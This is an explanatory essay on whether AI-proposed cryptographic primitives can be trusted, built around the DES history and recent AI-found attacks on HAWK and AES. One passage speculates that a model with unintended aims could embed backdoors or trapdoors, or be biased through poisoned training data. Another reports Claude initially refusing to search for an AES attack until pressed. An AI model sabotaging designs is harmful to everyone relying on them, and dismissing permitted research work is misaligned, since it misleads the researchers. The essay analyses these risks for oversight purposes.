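# Trust in machine-designed cryptography: checking AI-proposed primitives for hidden weaknesses and backdoors

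## What a cryptographic primitive is and what "secure" means

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. Engineers build secure systems from a small set of basic algorithms called primitives, such as ciphers, hash functions, signature schemes and random number generators. When a browser opens a web page, it uses a signature scheme to check that it has reached the genuine site, then a cipher to encrypt the traffic. Banks, messaging apps and software updates depend on mostly the same primitives, so a flaw in one affects many systems at once.

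Until recently, human experts designed these algorithms and other human experts tried to break them. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a model named Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of the most widely used cipher. They hope AI will also help design the next generation of primitives. Anyone who adopts such a design will want to know whether it has a hidden weakness, a flaw that makes it easier to break than the public believes. The flaw could be an accident, or the designer could have put it there deliberately, in which case it is called a backdoor.

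Flaws in an algorithm differ from flaws in the code that implements it. Anthropic's researchers had earlier used the same model to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that other programs call to encrypt something. Those vulnerabilities were programmers' mistakes, and correcting the library fixes them. A flaw in the algorithm is worse, because every correct implementation has it and the only fix is to use a different algorithm. The question of whether to trust a machine-designed primitive is about this second kind of flaw.

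### Ciphers, hash functions and random number generators

A block cipher uses a key to scramble a fixed-size block of data, so that anyone with the same key can unscramble it. The usual example is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted after a public competition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations, in which each key determines one way of matching every possible input block with an output block. AES blocks are 128 bits long (a bit is a 0 or a 1), and keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long.

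AES scrambles each 16-byte block in rounds. It arranges the bytes in a four-by-four grid. In each round it replaces every byte with another from a fixed lookup table, the S-box, then shifts the rows of the grid, mixes the columns, and combines the result with a round key. The last round skips the column mixing. AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14. A procedure called the key schedule expands the user's key into the round keys, of which AES-128 needs 11.

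The S-box is small but essential because it is the cipher's only non-linear step. Without it, the cipher would be a set of linear equations that an attacker with a few matching inputs and outputs could solve with school algebra. Each round also makes the relation between input and output harder to trace, so cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds, called round-reduced ciphers, to see how far attacks can get. The Anthropic attack on AES works against 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, leaving three rounds as the safety margin.

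A hash function takes an input of any length and, without using a key, produces a short output of fixed length. Nobody should be able to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs with the same output (a collision). Collisions are easier to find because each new output can match any earlier one. For SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit outputs, a brute-force search should find a collision after about 2^128 tries, and an input that gives a chosen output after about 2^256.

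Random number generators supply the keys that other primitives use. A typical one starts from a short unpredictable seed, perhaps gathered from electrical noise, and expands it into a long stream of bits. The stream has to look random, which statistical tests can check. It also has to be unpredictable to someone who has seen earlier parts of it, which those tests can't establish. Anyone who works out the generator's internal state can compute the keys it produces next.

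### Public-key primitives

AES works only if both parties already hold the same key. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes it as three algorithms: one generates a public key and a matching secret key, one encrypts with the public key, and one decrypts with the secret key. In a signature scheme, the signer uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it.

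All of these schemes need a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and elliptic curves supply one. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, as hours wrap round on a clock. A fixed rule "adds" any two points to give another point on the curve, and this addition obeys enough of the ordinary laws of arithmetic for mathematicians to call the system a group. Adding n copies of a point P gives nP. A computer can do this quickly even when n has more than seventy digits, because it can keep doubling. To reach 100P, it computes 2P, 4P, 8P, 16P, 32P and 64P, then adds 64P, 32P and 4P, which takes eight operations instead of 99. A 256-bit n takes about 500 at most. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method for finding n from P and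 nP takes about 2^128 steps, so n can serve as the secret key and nP as the public key.

A large enough quantum computer would make the backward step easy. Post-quantum cryptography, the effort to find public-key schemes that would resist attack by such a machine, relies heavily on lattices. Patton and Schwabe explain the idea with a simplified version of ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on a key. Suppose a user publishes a square table of numbers A and the result t = As, where s is a secret list of numbers and the arithmetic wraps round at 3329. Anyone can recover s by multiplying t by the inverse of A. To prevent this, the user adds a second secret list e of small errors and publishes t = As + e instead. The same multiplication now gives s + A⁻¹e, and because the entries of A⁻¹ are large and irregular, the extra term hides s.

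This is the learning-with-errors problem, which can also be described geometrically. A lattice is an infinite regular grid of points. All pairs of lists (x, y) for which Ax + y equals zero, after wrapping round, form such a grid, and recovering the small numbers in s and e means finding the grid point closest to a given target. A person can do that by eye in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions the best public algorithms would take far too long to be feasible.

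### The security level

Cryptographers measure a primitive's security by the work the best known attack requires. If that attack takes about 2^128 steps, the primitive has a security level of 128 bits, and each further bit doubles the work. Against a sound cipher with a 128-bit key, nobody can do much better than trying every key, so the security level matches the key length.

An RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second in the benchmarks in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. If one hash counts as one step, 2^40 steps would take that card 1.1 × 10^12 ÷ 2.77 × 10^10 ≈ 40 seconds. Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, put the whole Bitcoin network at around 10^21 hashes per second, equivalent to about 36 billion of those cards.

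| Steps | One RTX 5090 | The whole Bitcoin network |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 40 seconds | about a billionth of a second |
| 2^64 | 21 years | about 0.02 seconds |
| 2^128 | 4 × 10^20 years | 11 billion years |

These figures are rough, because a step in some other attack may take more computation than a hash, and mining machines can only compute hashes. A rich organisation could plainly break 64-bit security, but breaking 128-bit security would take every Bitcoin miner in the world most of the present age of the universe.

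Different primitives need keys of different sizes to reach the same security level because the attacks on them differ. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, which sets out NIST's figures, lists AES-128, a 256-bit elliptic curve and a 3072-bit modulus for factoring-based schemes such as RSA at 128 bits of security. NIST rates newer schemes by comparing them directly with established primitives. In slides on the move to post-quantum standards, Regenscheid (2026) listed the smallest version of the signature standard ML-DSA in a category benchmarked against the hash function SHA3-256, and the largest in one benchmarked against AES-256.

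A security level can fall without any change to the primitive, since it depends on which attacks people know. HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic's researchers attacked, had already survived two rounds of expert review. Recovering a key for its small version, HAWK-256, was expected to take 2^64 steps. Claude Mythos Preview then found a symmetry that had been there from the start but that nobody had exploited. Using it reduced the work to 2^38 steps, about 67 million times fewer.

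### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Cryptographers still follow this principle, assuming that an attacker knows the whole algorithm and that only the key is secret. An algorithm is hard to keep secret because millions of devices contain it, and someone will eventually take one apart. Users can also replace a stolen key in seconds, whereas replacing an algorithm takes years. The principle also means that outsiders can examine a primitive before they rely on it, so a designer who wants to put a backdoor in a published primitive has to hide it from reviewers who can read the whole design.

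Cryptographers then specify what else the attacker has. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some messages and their encrypted forms, which happens easily in practice because many files begin with the same standard header. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can pick any inputs, have them encrypted under a fixed unknown key, and study the results. Anthropic describes this as the most common assumption in work on ciphers like AES. It deliberately gives the attacker a lot of power, because a cipher that withstands a strong attacker will also withstand a weaker one.

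The assumptions about what an attacker can do can be far more generous than is realistic. The attack on seven-round AES builds on earlier work that allows the attacker 2^105 chosen blocks, or about 6.5 × 10^20 terabytes of data. Nobody will ever carry it out, but cryptographers still count it as a result because it shows how much of the safety margin remains.

Recovering the key breaks a public-key scheme completely, but the scheme also fails the usual definition of security if an attacker can learn anything about the message from the encrypted text and the public key. Patton and Schwabe express the hardness of learning with errors in a similar way, as a game in which a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a genuine t = As + e or a list of purely random numbers. The problem counts as hard if no attacker can guess the result of the toss correctly noticeably more than half the time.

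### Why weakness is easier to prove than strength

One working attack is enough to show that a primitive is insecure. If the attack is practical to run, anyone can test it by picking a random key and checking whether the attack finds it. Anthropic's researchers tested an attack on a shortened version of the cipher LEA this way, and it took a few hours. Attacks that need too much computation to run are harder to check. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that an attack on seven-round AES was correct, although other people can still check the finite argument behind it line by line.

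No primitive has been conclusively proved secure, with one famous exception, the one-time pad. It encrypts a message by adding a key to it. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this gives perfect secrecy if the key is random, as long as the message and never reused. The one-time pad is rarely practical, because the two parties must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined.

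An unconditional proof that a cipher with a short key is secure would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in such a time. Finding a cipher's key belongs to NP, since an attacker with a few messages and their encrypted versions can test a guessed key almost instantly. If P equals NP, there is also a polynomial-time way to find the key, so proving that no such method exists would prove that P and NP differ.

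Whether P differs from NP was still an open question in early December 2026, though theorists no longer regard an answer as remote. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, a version of the problem for computations made up of additions and multiplications. The next day, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%.

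Settling whether P equals NP would do less for cryptography than one might expect. A former NIST cryptographer told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, that a proof that P equals NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, because the method could still be too slow to use. A proof that they differ would show that some problems in NP are hard in their worst cases, but a cipher's users pick keys at random, so nearly every key has to be hard to find. P and NP also concern how difficulty grows with input size, while AES-128 has one fixed size. To prove AES-128 strong, someone would have to show that every possible attack takes something like 2^128 steps, including attacks no one has thought of.

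Cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that a particular problem, such as learning with errors, takes too long to solve. They can often prove that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving such a problem (a reduction), but the evidence that the problem itself is hard is that capable people have tried to solve it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and for how long. Assumptions with a good record are sometimes refuted. Many theorists had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis since around 2000. It implies that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), as Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog.

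That algorithm is still very slow. Writing the search for an AES key as a 3SAT problem would produce thousands of variables, and trying the keys one by one would probably be faster. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme. Her example is a lattice attack that Anthropic published that November. A review group of cryptographers judged that it would need more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than known attacks.

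The best known attack is only the best one known to the public. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a statement by the US National Security Agency that AI companies have told the government of recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency had also signed a joint statement reporting no immediate and widespread threat, and the two statements are compatible. But if some of those discoveries remain unpublished, the published security levels of the affected systems are already too high, and outside reviewers cannot tell which systems these are.

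## Why a designer who can break ciphers could propose a weak one

An organisation that can break existing ciphers seems well placed to design better ones. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Doge Protocol asked NIST's post-quantum mailing list whether AI might learn to break cryptography or devise new schemes (*Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*). Thomas Braun replied that if an AI could break human designs, people might ask a future version of ChatGPT for primitives that can be broken only by trying every key.

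The case against taking such an answer on trust has four premises:

1. The designer knows an attack that the public does not.
2. Among the many designs that resist every known attack, some fall to the unknown one.
3. Reviewers test mainly against known attacks.
4. Nobody can assume that the designer wants to avoid the weak designs, or is able to.

If all four conditions hold, a primitive can pass every public test and still be weak. The knowledge gap is the set of attacks that the designer knows and the reviewers don't. The designer can exploit this gap even if weak designs are rare. Suppose one acceptable design in a million falls to the secret attack. A designer who picks at random will almost never choose a weak one, but a designer who wants one can have a computer test candidates until it finds one, after about a million tries.

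The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main US cipher before AES, is a good test of the argument because its designers knew about a powerful attack about 16 years before the public did.

### Differential cryptanalysis on one S-box

An IBM team designed DES around 1974, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) adopted it in 1977. It encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The standard listed the S-boxes in full without explaining how IBM had chosen them.

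For over a decade, no published attack did much better than trying the keys one by one. Then Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, introduced a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker obtains the encryptions of pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the results differ. The difference between two strings of bits, computed with an operation called XOR, has a 1 wherever they disagree and a 0 wherever they agree. DES also uses XOR to mix key bits into the data. This flips the same positions in both messages, so their difference doesn't change, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

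The S-boxes change differences unevenly. In the first S-box of DES, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. An even spread would give each of the 16 possible output differences two pairs, but eight of those differences never occur, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs.

This unevenness gives away key bits, as Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, show with an example. The attacker knows the six data bits heading for the S-box in each message, but not the six key bits that DES mixes in just before they arrive. Only some keys are consistent with the output difference that the attacker sees:

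| Data bits in the two messages | Output difference | Keys still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 000001 and 110101 | 1101 | 000111, 010001, 010111, 011101, 100011, 100101, 101001, 110011 |
| 100001 and 010101 | 0011 | 000000, 010100, 010111, 100000, 100011, 110100 |

One pair of messages narrows the 64 possible keys to eight. Only the keys 010111 and 100011 appear in both rows, and a pair with a different input difference can distinguish between them.

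An attacker on the whole cipher sees only the input to the first round and the output of the last, and has to predict the differences in between. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds and holds each time with a probability of about 1/234. To cover twelve rounds it must hold six times in a row, which happens for about one in 234^6 ≈ 2^47 pairs, so their attack on all 16 rounds needs about 2^47 chosen messages. They broke DES with only eight rounds in under two minutes on a personal computer of the time.

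### What IBM and the NSA did with their lead

IBM's designers had known the technique since 1974. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) and published the rules the team had followed. Under one rule, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference may share an output difference. Other rules force any pattern of differences to pass through many S-boxes, which multiplies small probabilities together. The team kept the technique secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened an American advantage.

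The silence made people suspicious. At an NBS workshop, a group of mathematicians discussed the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" as a potential weakness. The structure was real, but they could not tell whether it protected the cipher or gave someone a way to break it.

Biham and Shamir's results, which anyone can recompute, show that IBM used its secret knowledge to strengthen the S-boxes in DES. They found that about 97% of the ciphers made with random S-boxes could be broken using around 2^20 pairs of messages. Changing one entry in one of the real S-boxes can reduce the number of pairs needed to about 2^37, and even reordering the eight S-boxes can make the cipher much weaker.

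However, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the NSA and IBM settled on 56, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified agency history. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, and had not tampered with the design. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could test 10^12 keys per second. At that speed, trying every key would take under five minutes at 48 bits, about 20 hours at 56, and seven months at 64.

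The NSA's own account is more innocent. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports a talk by Dickie George, an NSA official who had evaluated DES in the 1970s. He said the agency changed the S-boxes to withstand practical attacks and added no backdoor. On the short key, he said the evaluators had not expected DES to stay in use so long. Most of the scientists the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. The accounts differ somewhat on who did what to the S-boxes, and George admitted that the notes of different NSA teams conflicted.

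The NSA may have wanted a cipher that was strong against everyone except the organisation with the biggest computers, or it may have believed 56 bits was enough. Either way, it knew more than public researchers did, and the cipher ended up with stronger S-boxes but a weaker key. If IBM had used its knowledge to choose weak S-boxes, reviewers in 1977 would have had no published attack that could reveal the weakness.

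### How well the premises hold up

Some cryptographers doubt that important secret attacks exist. In the NIST thread that Doge Protocol started, Daniel Apon wrote in 2025 that learning algorithms would make no appreciable progress on learning with errors. Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger says that no attack run on an ordinary computer will break RSA or elliptic curves at practical sizes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). They may be right, but the argument only requires a secret attack on the new scheme, which the designer chooses. Some gap between private and public knowledge probably does exist now. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic or both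 were holding unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography.

A gap might close quickly, though, if others soon rediscover the attack. The record is mixed. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, but then several people found it at almost the same time. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 and that Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before several of Biham and Shamir's papers. AI could shorten the interval, since rival companies train similar models, but a capable model won't necessarily rediscover an attack. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), none of the five leading models tested reproduced the efficient attack on the signature scheme AIMer, which appeared after their training data ended. The test used models from July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

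Even a gap of a year or two can do lasting damage, because someone who records encrypted traffic from the first day can read all of it, and replacing the cipher later doesn't protect those messages. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, wants AI companies to narrow the gap by giving academics access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and by publishing their failed attacks as well as their successful ones.

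A wide safety margin might make the gap harmless. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) points out that cryptographers are conservative and assume breakthroughs will come. He thinks a version of AES with 512-bit blocks and keys and 128 rounds would be safe unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what we understand. This is a strong objection for ciphers, at least when the designer is honest and users can accept the extra computation.

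Designers set their security margins by the attacks they know. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, started with four rounds. After den Boer broke it, its designers moved to eight rounds, which Biham and Shamir broke with about 128 chosen messages. The designers then allowed any even number of rounds, but the same technique is still faster than trying every key for versions with up to 31 rounds. Other researchers tried to make DES immune by giving it S-boxes with perfectly even output differences. But this evenness means that some input differences produce no output difference with a probability of 1/16, so a pattern useful to an attacker holds far more often than the 1/234 probability in the original. Even with 29 rounds, the modified cipher was weaker than ordinary 16-round DES.

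Extra rounds help because each one multiplies a pattern's probability by a number below one. If a dishonest designer builds in a pattern that always holds, that number is one, and adding rounds will not remove the pattern. Public-key schemes don't have rounds to add in the same way. Schneier considers them easier targets than ciphers because they give an attacker more mathematical structure to use. He also considers the newer lattice schemes easier targets than RSA.

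Reviewers try known attacks, look for odd structure and try to invent new methods. Coppersmith credits a 1976 report by Hellman and colleagues with working out several of IBM's S-box rules by reverse engineering, but knowing these rules did not reveal the attack they guarded against. Standard tests may also miss backdoors. *By-Design Backdooring of Encryption System* describes BEA-1, a cipher similar to AES with a deliberate backdoor, which according to its designers passed all the tests and analyses that NIST and the NSA officially consider. Human reviewers may also struggle to keep up. Coin Insider notes that Claude developed the seven-round AES attack in about a week, a fraction of the time that people needed to check it.

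George argued that the NSA had good reason to want a strong DES, because the US government and American banks would depend on it. AI companies could make a similar argument, since they encrypt their own data too. This incentive is real evidence of good intentions, but the NSA also had it when it argued for the shorter key. Route Fifty reports that George also doubted the agency had been skilled enough to hide anything outside experts would have missed. That may have been true of a backdoor, but the NSA and IBM did keep a method of attack secret from those experts for 16 years.

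A well-intentioned designer can still fail to make a cipher strong. IBM's rules required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to a linear function of the input bits. As far as Coppersmith remembered, no rule covered combinations of output bits. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, which was new when Coppersmith wrote, needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. Despite years of secret knowledge, the IBM team had left DES more exposed to linear cryptanalysis, which it apparently hadn't considered, than to the differential attack it had considered.

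Language models also make unintentional mistakes in cryptography. *CIPHER* (2026) found high rates of vulnerability in cryptographic code from seven widely used models, and explicit instructions to write secure code lowered those rates only modestly. Writing code is a different task from designing a cipher, and models have improved since, but telling a model to produce secure work is evidently not enough.

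### Error, silence, backdoor and trapdoor

The four premises allow for several kinds of weak proposal, which differ in what the designer knew and in who can exploit the weakness.

In the simplest case, the designer makes an honest error, as happened with FEAL and the S-boxes with even output differences. The designer gets no advantage from the flaw and would presumably welcome help in finding it. The natural remedies are more review and a wider security margin.

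A designer might also notice a flaw after proposing the primitive and say nothing, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or because the flaw is useful. Nothing in the algorithm would distinguish this from an honest error, because the designer introduced the flaw by accident. Any evidence would be in the designer's notes or, for an AI system, in the logs of its work. Outsiders can also keep quiet about a weakness. When NTT proposed FEAL, people at IBM and the NSA already had a technique that could break it.

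The simplest kind of backdoor works for anyone who finds it, so it endangers a designer whose own side uses the primitive. If the NSA had put S-boxes into DES that were weak against differential cryptanalysis, American banks that used DES would have been exposed as soon as Biham and Shamir published the technique. George's argument about incentives is most convincing for this kind of backdoor.

A designer has the least reason to avoid a weakness when it is a trapdoor, which works only with a secret that the designer holds, such as a particular number. Other people may discover the trapdoor and still be unable to use it, so the designer can recommend the primitive to both friends and enemies. The random number generator Dual EC is the best-known suspected case. The short DES key had a little of the same effect without any secret, because everyone could see the weakness but only an organisation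 with millions of dollars to spend could exploit it.

### Who could be at fault in a machine's proposal

With DES, people suspected IBM and the NSA. When an AI model proposes a primitive, there are more parties to consider, and a precaution against one may not protect against another.

The person giving the instructions could ask the model for a cipher with a hidden weakness and publish only the cipher. Publishing the instructions so that other people can rerun them would help, but someone could still run innocent instructions a thousand times and keep the one result that happened to be weak.

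The model's developer could train it to favour designs vulnerable to an attack the developer has kept secret. Rerunning the same instructions on that model would reproduce the bias, so reviewers would need a model from a different developer. A government could press the company to introduce such a bias or to stay silent about a flaw, as the NSA asked IBM to keep its design criteria secret. According to Route Fifty, the NSA decided early on not to submit its own candidate for DES because it felt that "there wouldn't be a lot of trust", and its later ciphers Simon and Speck met with distrust.

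An outsider or a rogue employee could tamper with the model's training without the company knowing, for example by adding material that recommends a subtly flawed construction. If that material came from the public internet, other companies' models might have learned from it too, and comparing proposals from different models would then be less useful than it looks.

Finally, and most speculatively, the model could have aims that its developer did not intend, and being able to read other people's messages might serve those aims. To use a trapdoor, the model would have to store the secret somewhere, or later copies of the model would have to be able to work it out again. An ordinary backdoor would be simpler, since a later copy could find the weakness again by studying the published design. In either case, investigators would learn nothing by questioning the company's staff, because none of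 them would know about the weakness.

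## What AI systems can already break, and what they have designed

The case against trusting a machine's proposal starts from a knowledge gap, so its strength today depends on what AI companies can break that outside cryptographers cannot. Since July 2026 Anthropic has published attacks on a signature scheme, on several shortened ciphers and on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish the methods. There is much less evidence that AI can design a good primitive.

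### The attack on HAWK

After 18 months of evaluation, NIST chose HAWK as one of nine signature schemes for the third round of its search for additional post-quantum signatures (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's view that a primary challenge for HAWK would be gaining a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

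HAWK's secret key is a tidy description of a lattice, a grid of points, using short steps from one point to the next. Its public key is a scrambled description of the same lattice. Recovering a tidy description from the scrambled one is called the lattice isomorphism problem. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote for general readers, the designers used a lattice with a lot of algebraic structure to make the keys small and signing fast.

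Humans supplied the first of the attack's two parts. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice, a non-obvious way to move the grid exactly onto itself, could reduce the problem to at most half its size. That would halve HAWK's bits of security. They did not know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, and they presented their work as a reason for confidence in one of HAWK's assumptions. HAWK's designers had amended that assumption after another group found a symmetry that broke the original version.

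Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. The numbers in HAWK's algebra have the form a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + …, where some power of ζ equals 1. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power but preserves sums and products, so it is a symmetry of the number system. Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026) that it also gives a symmetry of the secret key's lattice. An attacker can recover this symmetry by finding the shortest vector in a second, public lattice. For HAWK-256, that means solving a series of shortest-vector problems in dimension 129, about half the dimension the best earlier attack needed.

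This symmetry reduced the work of breaking HAWK-256 to 2^38 steps, few enough for the Anthropic researchers' program to recover a key in a few hours on one server. Larger versions lost more bits of security but remain infeasible to break. Doubling the key size would restore the security level, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process on 29 July 2026.

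Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

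The knowledge gap was small in one sense. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent said that, looking back, only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. But the missing step reduced the security of the largest version of HAWK by 106 bits. Anthropic had told the HAWK team in June, so for a month or more a few people knew about a serious weakness while other reviewers went on evaluating the scheme.

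### Attacks on shortened ciphers

The attack on seven-round AES-128 is a meet-in-the-middle attack, an older technique in which the attacker computes part of the cipher in advance, stores the results in an enormous table, and later looks up values from the rest of the cipher in it. In the best earlier version, one stage had to look up each of 256 possible values. Claude devised a kind of fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before, a gain of about eight to ten bits.

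Claude at first declined to look for a new attack on AES, saying the cipher was too well studied for anyone to improve on the known ones. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new, but gave it no technical ideas in these messages. Three days after the last change of target, the model came up with the Möbius Bridge. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic might have concluded that a leading model had examined AES and found nothing. A model's failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence that a cipher is strong, unless outsiders know how hard the model tried.

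The results on two less-studied ciphers, LEA and Serpent, are more dramatic because they turned theoretical attacks into ones that people can run. LEA is meant for low-power devices, and Serpent is an older and very cautious design.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps (expected) | 2^38 steps |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 steps | 2^108 steps |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 steps | 2^182 steps |
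| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen texts | same texts, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of texts, 2^86 steps | under 2^30 texts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 pairs of texts, 2^90 decryptions | practical to run |

The 2^30 texts for LEA take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anthropic had not published full details of the LEA and Serpent attacks when it announced them. It also reported less than tenfold gains against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. None of these attacks threatens a full cipher.

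### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that unreleased Claude models found. The most prominent one concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

In the simplified version of ML-KEM described earlier, the public table A could be any square of random numbers. The real scheme saves space by building A from 256-by-256 blocks, each generated from a list of 256 numbers. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured. An unstructured scheme chooses every entry in the table independently, which takes more space but gives an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

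Claude found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the width of a block. This grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential such as 2^n. When n rises from 256 to 1024, 2^n goes from 2^256 to 2^1024, while n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, goes only from 2^64 to 2^100. These figures illustrate rates of growth, not actual running times, because the exponent in the real algorithm is much larger.

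Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several cryptographers, who joined with others to form the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Previously known attacks need much less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

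The new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more blocks. Extra blocks raise the exponent in the algorithm's running time.

CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and it does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, thinks the gap between the theoretical attack and a practical one remains very large, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Anthropic reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme. Its other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. In the announcement, which thezvi reprinted, the company still called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of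 the strongest public-key algorithms available, but said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

The group advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids and asked NIST to standardise more schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

### The December notices

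On the day the lattice papers appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. His list, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), included factoring, discrete logarithms (the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography) and lattice problems.

On 2 December the NSA issued its warning about AI companies' discoveries and advised operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it signed a joint statement with two other agencies that played down the immediate threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement did not name the affected systems. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers, according to Hindustan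 Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed the government's advice.

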